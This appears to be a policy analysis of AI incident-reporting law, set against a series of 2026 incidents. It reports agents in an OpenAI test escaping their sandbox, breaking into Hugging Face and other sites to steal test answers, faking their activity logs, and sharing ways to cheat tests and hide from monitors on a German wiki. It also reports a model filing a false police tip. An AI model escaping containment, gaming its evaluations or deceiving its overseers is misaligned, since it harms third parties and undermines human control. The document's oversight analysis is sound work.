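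Requiring developers to report when a model reaches a certain capability could alert officials before anything goes wrong. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee drew up amendments to SB 53 that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, what they had done in response, and whether they could still shut a model down in an emergency. The final law requires companies to define thresholds in their frameworks, but not to report when a model crosses one. Large developers disclose the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, or in the confidential summaries if they have assessed the risk of internal use.

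The EU uses the amount of computation spent on training as a rough substitute for a model's capability. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Computation is easy to measure but doesn't show what a model can do. A test like Heron's is much more informative, but its result depends on how hard the company tries to bring out dangerous abilities. A company that had to report every alarming result might run fewer tests.

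Even a perfect capability test would miss some dangers, because a less capable model can still cause harm if a company gives it access to important systems and nobody monitors it. Officials who received only capability reports would know that Heron could attack a power network, but not that someone had switched off its monitoring. To learn that, they would also need reports of near misses.

### The federal rule that never took effect

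The US government once planned reporting rules that would apply even without an incident. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training the largest models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

In September 2024, the department proposed making these reports quarterly. Companies that were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the department. They would then have had to answer questions about their training, the security of their model weights and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously.

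President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized its proposed rule. The state laws kept the rule's threshold for computing power but not its requirement for regular reports on test results. Under the federal rule, Heron's developer would probably have had to tell the department about the blackout test, whether or not it planned to release the model.

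### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two failed attempts at preemption in Congress before the White House published its own AI policy framework in March 2026. In that framework, the White House calls on Congress to preempt state laws, including those that regulate AI development.

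The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". IAPP reports that the order uses Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding, among other methods. DWT says the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress.

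The main proposals in Congress would combine national disclosure rules with limits on what states can do. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

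On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. As of early December 2026, neither Obernolte proposal was law, and the FRONTIER Act will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. SB 53 remains in force, and companies have less than a month to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws.

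Supporters of a national rule want to spare companies from differing state requirements. From January, a developer will have to report a single critical safety incident to four offices in three states, under two deadlines. The burden is modest for now because the three states define an incident in the same way and ask for similar facts, but it could grow if more states write their own rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. Kudon complained that Illinois had already departed from the idea of three states following one framework by adding audits.

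A better reason for a national rule is that a dangerous model threatens people outside the state where its developer works. Federal agencies employ experts on nuclear and biological weapons, have intelligence about foreign hackers, and can handle classified information. An emergency office in Sacramento might not understand a report about Heron, or know that a foreign government was already trying to steal the model. A federal law could also cover developers that avoid the three states.

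Opponents of preemption don't necessarily object to a national standard. Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker rules, officials would learn less than they do now. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states require more, though companies would then lose some of the uniformity they want.

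Uniform rules may also develop without Congress. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. Engine reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar state bills, endorsed the Illinois law and called the approach a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set the standard for the country. This would give companies one set of rules, but voters in the other 47 states would have little say in them.

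The state laws already offer a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. Each lets the state accept a federal reporting standard at least substantially equivalent to its own, which developers can then choose to follow instead. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their federal reports. Illinois, under the version its senate passed, would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

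## Did disclosure laws catch the AI incidents of 2026?

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and had confined the agents to a sandbox. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test, taking credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

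A California official later said that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The public found out anyway, first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI.

### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates in this timeline come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchange messages through an internal OpenAI service and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
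| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board; they advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the internal service; OpenAI adds safeguards and resumes cyber tests on 7 July | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
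| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own test and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents had also used accounts on four other services | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | The public |

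Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from end to end. The company didn't yet know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection. If SB 53 had covered the breach, a report to the state would not have been due until 4 August. Most of the delay came earlier, as some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem nearly eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages in early July, but it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it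 to act sooner.

OpenAI's 21 July announcement, which the company called preliminary, mentioned none of the earlier alerts (OpenAI, 2026). Someone who read only that post would have thought the agents had surprised everyone.

### Why the breach was not a "critical safety incident"

SB 53 requires a report when someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights and a person dies or is injured as a result. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models it hosts for the public, and nobody was hurt.

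A company must also report harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materializes. Nobody has published the cost of the breach, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the financial harm as limited.

The law requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without such harm, a breach doesn't trigger this rule, however many companies the agents break into. Many readers would still expect this breach to count as a loss of control. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

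The remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, came much closer to covering the breach. To qualify, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. They said the agents might instead have simply used every available means to solve the task, and that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Some of the missing evidence came in August, when outside investigators reported, according to Mission Local, that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception.

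The law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's evaluation. It covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible mistakes more serious, so a model's skill at hacking can't be enough by itself. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said such groups of agents dramatically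 change what attackers can do. A lawyer for the state could have built a case on those statements, but would still have had to connect a search for test answers to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

So the state's conclusion was defensible but not obvious. The condition is also hard to apply, because a company must determine whether its model deceived it, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether to report. Often only a long investigation can establish this, yet an incident report is meant to tell officials that such an investigation is needed.

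### The hearing of 10 August

On 10 August, two California Assembly committees, including the one responsible for privacy and consumer protection, held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told them that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings 16 days later.

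*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's briefing paper for the hearing, summarised SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that could plausibly have applied.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She said none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. The public can't check compliance because incident reports are confidential. If the office has received no reports, the companies may have had no qualifying incidents, or may have decided for themselves that their incidents didn't qualify.

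A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since officials would learn nothing about AI from a report of a laptop stolen from an AI company's car park. But legislators could exclude ordinary break-ins by requiring companies to report only incidents that a model causes.

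Even if the office had decided that SB 53 applied, OpenAI could have met its duty with a very brief report. According to Arnold and Llerena, such a report need not say, for example, how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how long the company took to notice, or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's August report addressed all three to some extent, but OpenAI wrote it voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to set more detailed requirements and to investigate serious cases.

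### Senator Wiener and the vetoed bill

In July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought it was a strong law. By September he agreed with those who thought California had made a mistake in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, and left him to negotiate a narrower one. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

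He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", for example because a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested. The incident didn't have to involve deception or an injury. But OpenAI could still have disputed that the breach increased the risk of a mass-casualty event or a very costly attack, much as it could under SB 53.

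SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, argues that these requirements could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor who visited once a year might easily have missed a message board that appeared in May, but a company expecting an audit might have written clearer rules about when to stop a test.

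Wiener was running for Congress when he made these remarks and had an obvious interest in being proved right. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing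 companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. The strength of the objection depends on which developers the duties would cover. SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for large developers, and legislators could do the same here.

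OpenAI's definition of a serious incident has a more important weakness. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not what staff found on 5 July, when agents had taken control of a service inside OpenAI's own network, because no third party had yet lost anything confidential. Yet this was the last clear warning before the breach. If the law had required OpenAI to report it within New York's 72-hour deadline, officials would have known by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week too late. Three days would have given a state office little time to act, but OpenAI might have been slower to restart its tests if it had just had to explain the problem to the government.

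Arnold and Llerena would instead ask which events would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest requiring reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would count even if it harmed nobody. Their test fits the events of 5 July much better than OpenAI's does, but it is vaguer, and a company's lawyers could disagree for weeks about whether a result was "unexpected", so they also want an agency to have authority to write detailed rules and revise them as officials learn more.

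California does not appear to have changed SB 53's incident rules in 2026. The legislature finished its session on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, so any change will now have to wait for the next session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists two new laws on independent AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813, among the session's main results, but its key takeaways don't mention AI incident reporting. On 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

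### How other incidents came to light

The Hugging Face breach was unusual because the victim noticed it quickly. Most of the other incidents took months to become public, and several came out without the company's help.

In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the safety non-profit Nightingale searched the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. On DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents, about half of them from accounts whose names suggested a link to OpenAI. The agents had used the site since May to share ways of cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. Reuters published the findings on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known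 for weeks and kept quiet. Others said legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation, which OpenAI denied.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI then confirmed the incident. The company said that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI had a point about the missing standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not have covered these events either.

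European law may have done better. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date is the important detail. If OpenAI sent the report before 4 September, the EU's rules gave officials information that the public and Congress did not have. If OpenAI sent it afterwards, officials may have learned about the incident from the news. Representative Pat Ryan said he and Greg Casar had already asked OpenAI about similar cases and that the company had refused to answer.

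Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outside researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. Two weeks later, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described undisclosed attacks on other targets, including the University of New Mexico, and evidence that the agents might still have been active that month.

In June, OpenAI's agents also broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not reach anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September and said his government had heard about the breaches almost three months after they happened. OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have notified Australia sooner after discovering them, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian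 government websites without authorization*.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) links the notices to a broad review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face breach. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four Australian government bodies were among those notified. A notice lets the recipient check its systems, but other people learn the details only if the recipient or OpenAI publishes them.

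Anthropic found its cases mainly by looking for them. A review prompted by the Hugging Face news found the three intrusions it announced on 30 July. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

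| Incident | When it happened | Who revealed it publicly | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim, then the company | 16 and 21 July | 3 and 8 days |
| Other accounts used in that attack | July | The company | 28 July | About 2 weeks |
| Three intrusions by Anthropic's models | Earlier in 2026 | The company | 30 July | Months |
| German wiki | From May | Outside investigators, helped by insiders | 4 September | Over 3 months |
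| Australian health portal | June | The victim, after the company told it | 23 September | Almost 3 months |
| Activity affecting over 100 organisations | Various dates | The company | By early October | Varies |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | The company | 9 October | Over 2 months |

None of these public disclosures is known to have been made because the law required it. The delays are also measured from different starting points. An organisation that finds an old incident in its records and publishes it the next day will still have a delay of months, so a long delay may reflect poor monitoring, secrecy or both.

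### Would the companies have told the public anyway?

Companies revealed more than half of the incidents in the table without any law forcing them to. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed a separate escape. According to KQED, an unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Next Web reports that Meta disclosed its own breakout soon afterwards. A critic of mandatory reporting could reasonably argue that the public learned a great deal in a few months, in more detail than SB 53 would have required.

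But OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. By the time the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence and might soon have identified the attacker itself. Incidents that no victim had noticed are a better test of voluntary disclosure, and there the record is mixed. Anthropic published the three intrusions that it found in its own files. OpenAI reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks and said nothing until Reuters published the story.

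Nobody knows how many other incidents remain secret. KQED noted that companies that had disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents, or may have kept them quiet. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, the companies that publish most attract the most scrutiny. Requiring every large developer to report incidents would at least stop penalising the candid ones.

### Would wider rules produce too many reports?

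The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wants narrow legal definitions. It argues that near misses can matter for safety but that voluntary channels are usually better for collecting and analysing them. Such channels can work well, as they do in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studies nine safety-critical industries, considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, so legislators needn't choose between them. However, after the wiki incident it is hard to be confident that AI companies would report their most embarrassing near misses voluntarily.

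The number of reports officials receive depends on what the law requires developers to report. A duty to report every attempt by a model to bypass a safeguard would produce far more reports than a duty to report only unauthorised activity on another organisation's systems. If OpenAI sent 100 notices, and each had required a separate report, one official working full time and spending two hours on each would have finished in five weeks. Other developers would also file reports, and some reports would take much longer than two hours, but a small team could still manage them.

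Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the work of reporting without narrowing the definition. Companies could send a short notice of a serious incident while they are still containing it, and send details later. They could combine less urgent events into periodic reports, which would help officials see patterns, such as agents at several companies learning the same trick. Short reports take little time to write, so the law can reasonably require many of them and reserve long ones for the worst cases.

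Writing the definition would still be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. An agency with the power to write rules could begin with a rough definition and correct it. California's emergency office has no broad power to write rules. New York's new office will have some of that power from January, but it probably can't add kinds of incident to the list that the legislature copied from SB 53.

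## Should governments be able to demand AI companies' internal information?

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state probably would not have learned that figure through SB 53, which requires a report on loss of control only if someone is hurt. But Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI and could question the company.

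Legislators write a reporting duty in advance, and the company decides whether an event falls under it. A power to demand information lets officials base their questions on what they have since learned. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious event, so they need investigative powers as well as reports. But officials can't ask about something they have never heard of, such as Heron.

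A duty to report also needs a penalty. In October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and called this a national security obligation. The task force's statement named no enforcement mechanism, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, as *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains. A company that kept quiet would risk angering the administration, but the statement gave officials no legal means of finding out what the company had withheld.

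### From document requests to resident inspectors

The mildest way for a government to request a company's internal information is to send a letter. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced one from a coalition of 15 states after the Hugging Face breach. A company can respond to such a letter by linking to its blog, without disclosing any internal information.

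A formal request for documents is stronger if officials can penalise a company for ignoring it or giving a misleading answer. They could obtain the evaluator's notes, her managers' replies and earlier drafts of the risk summary that Heron's developer sent to the state. The drafts and emails might show who had disagreed with the conclusion in the final summary. But the company's own staff would search for the documents, and perhaps nobody wrote down the most important conversations.

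A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or appear as a witness. If a company refuses, the agency can usually ask a judge to enforce the order, and defying the judge can lead to fines. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear with records about the "July 2026 Intrusion", the Hugging Face breach. When a witness has to testify, investigators can ask follow-up questions. If a manager had carefully written only that Heron has "appropriate safeguards", they could ask her under oath whether anyone had bypassed the filter. She would have to answer, and a deliberate lie would be a crime.

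Documents can describe only the tests that a company chose to run. With access to Heron itself, government testers could repeat the blackout test and try to get past the filter. How much they learned would depend on the depth of access. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators may need under the EU's code of practice: the model's internal calculations, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, its written reasoning, and a version with minimal safeguards, as far as security allows. A public chat window provides none of these. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Even excellent testers would learn only what Heron can do, not that an engineer had switched off its monitoring.

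METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. An inspector at the company's offices could check whether the monitors were running and whether anyone read their alerts, and could ask the engineers on duty to show how they would stop an escaped agent. Surprise visits are more informative, because a company with a week's notice can turn on monitoring that had been off.

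Nuclear regulation goes further. Since the late 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants, where they work every day, attend meetings and can enter without notice. The commission moves them after at most seven years, partly so that they don't grow too close to the staff they oversee. A resident inspector at Heron's developer could hear about the disabled monitoring the same week, without already knowing to ask about it.

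Inspectors who work on site can still miss a danger. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, but in 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. AI developers would be harder to inspect in some ways, because a power plant is on one site, whereas a developer's staff may work from several offices and run a model in data centres owned by other companies. An inspector would need access to the developer's computer systems more than a desk in its building.

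### Who can demand what

The table shows the legal powers of the main authorities that have sought information from frontier developers.

| Authority | Documents | Testimony | Tests of the model | Entry to offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes (Article 91) | Not under Articles 91 or 92 | Yes (Article 92) | Not under Articles 91 or 92 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | No general right |
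| California Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | No general right |
| UK and US testing institutes | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |

Of the powers discussed here, only the EU's were designed for general-purpose AI. Its AI Office gained them on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation the Act requires, and any further information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The office can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

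The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, notes that the requests were more substantial than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Companies that haven't signed the code of practice may receive more requests, because officials know less about how they comply.

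The Commission can also act on what it finds. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission may evaluate models before release. But the Act might not cover Heron if its developer never intended to sell it.

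The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

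California's investigation has gone furthest in public. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In his complaint, Bonta says that OpenAI has since supplied only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

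No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some of the redactions, such as protecting its victims' security. But if Bonta's account is right, a company can receive a subpoena and still control most of what officials learn for at least several weeks. The lawsuit gives him another way to get the information, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. That process often takes more than a year, and the judge may keep the most sensitive material sealed.

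### Why consumer protection law is an awkward fit

The FTC can investigate practices that may be unfair or deceptive. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Heron has no customers, and if its developer has never mentioned it, the developer has deceived nobody about it. The FTC would therefore struggle to justify investigating a test on a replica power network.

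The questions officials ask reflect these limits. In June, before the hacking incidents, a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of children and the elderly, AI models and internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Those are sensible questions about ChatGPT, but most of the answers would reveal little about whether a sandbox can contain an unreleased model.

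Bonta's complaint shows one way around the problem. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, an old legal claim that governments have used against polluters. The first claim works because OpenAI made promises. A company that had said nothing would be harder to pursue, which gives every developer a reason to promise less. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that officials can hold them to.

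Courts have read consumer law broadly before. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC treat a hotel chain's poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice after hackers stole guests' card details. The FTC could make a similar argument if an AI agent took people's data, but that argument would be much harder to make about a near miss inside a company's own network.

These investigations are also meant to prepare for lawsuits, so a company's lawyers have a strong reason to answer narrowly. In air crash investigations, by contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, but its job is to find causes. It can't fine anyone, and the law bars lawyers from using its conclusions as evidence in a damages claim. AI has no equivalent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that voluntary investigations of this year's incidents produced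 useful lessons but left important questions open, and that even the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

### Access by consent

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't compel developers to do anything, yet they have obtained unusually deep access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let them attack non-public versions of their safety filters. It may help that neither agency can fine a company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta can compel answers but says he has received much less.

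However, the companies decide which models the institutes see and when. At a British summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the British institute do so. A company is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide, or when a test would delay an important launch.

Governments could keep voluntary testing arrangements and hold a legal power to order tests in reserve. If Heron's developer knew that officials could order a test, it would have a reason to agree to one on friendlier terms. But a company's engineers might tell testers less if the testers could punish the company. Governments could reduce that risk by keeping the testing institute separate from the agency that issues fines.

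### "Trust but verify"

President Reagan often quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" to Mikhail Gorbachev, including in 1987 when they signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles. The treaty let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors live beside one in Utah. California's 2025 expert report applied the proverb to AI, and the Carnegie study of November 2026 develops the idea.

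Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma." AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better evidence eases the dilemma, but most of it comes from the companies, so governments need a way to check it.

Government access could also help honest companies. When a developer publishes a reassuring test result, customers can't easily tell whether the testing was careless or the reporting selective. An official who has seen the full records could confirm the result. Companies also have more reason to report accurately if they expect officials to check their reports against the records, even if officials check only one report in ten.

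The Hugging Face incident shows what officials might want to check. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short report leaves open, including how strongly the instructions and rewards pushed the agents towards cheating, how the models' safeguards differed from those in public products, and what would have to change before testing resumed. OpenAI later answered some of these questions voluntarily, but European politicians were unhappy about depending on voluntary disclosure. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

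By this standard, SB 53 relies heavily on trust. It gives the emergency office no power to test a model or question an engineer about a report. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Their argument strongly supports document requests and model testing, since both can check a specific claim. It supports resident inspectors less strongly, since they would be worth the expense and intrusion mainly if serious problems kept arising between reports.

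### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and American courts apply this limit to companies too. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement was reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state services, including abortion. Both decisions stand, and lower courts disagree about how much room *NIFLA* leaves for disclosure laws.

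Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more worrying for supporters of AI disclosure. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court found those requirements probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects, and California agreed not to enforce them in a February 2025 settlement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court upheld an order blocking the state from requiring companies to assess how their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments would have gone to the state and not the public.

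A developer could argue that a catastrophic-risk assessment is also an opinion on a controversial subject. The state could reply that the Ninth Circuit was protecting decisions about what people may read and say online, whereas a report on a broken sandbox concerns a safety failure. A government can demand a chemical company's accident records on the same grounds. How a court would rule on a forecast of AI catastrophe is uncertain.

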